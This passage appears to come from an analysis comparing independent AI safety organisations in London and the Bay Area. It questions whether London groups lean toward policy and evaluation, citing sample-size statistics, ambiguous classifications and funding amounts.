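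The sample is too small to support strong conclusions. Excluding Leap Labs and the groups that supply money, training or offices, there are fifteen organisations. Six of London's eight work on policy or evaluation, compared with three of the Bay Area's seven. Randomly assigning the fifteen to the two places would give London six or more of the nine policy and evaluation groups about 23% of the time.

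The result weakens further if Apollo is moved to the technical row. It could reasonably go there, because in May 2026 it made evaluations its second priority, behind research on how scheming arises. London's count would then fall to five of eight, and chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about 40% of the time. Apollo also has a governance team, which works on subjects such as companies handing important decisions over to AI. Faculty is just as hard to place, because most of its business has nothing to do with safety.

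The Bay Area groups are not a random sample either. Most are included because they fund, train, compete with or hire from the London ones, and a full list would have many more. The comparison also depends on the date chosen, because some groups have changed their work, though none did so because it moved city. In early 2022 MIRI would have belonged in the technical row. In early 2023 Leap Labs would have too, and Conjecture still had a large interpretability team.

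The division oversimplifies if it is applied to the two cities as a whole rather than to their independent organisations. Google DeepMind and AISI both have alignment researchers in London, and the count excludes them only because neither is independent. Bay Area groups also do plenty of policy work. Besides MIRI's treaty and METR's help for the European AI Office, Coefficient has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

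The claim holds much better for funding than for the number of organisations. Coefficient has recommended $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, and investors have put $207 million into Goodfire. These three Bay Area groups doing technical research account for about $437 million, more than 40 times what Conjecture raised. But Coefficient chose to fund two of the three in a single year, so a few different decisions by one funder could have greatly changed the comparison between London and the Bay Area.
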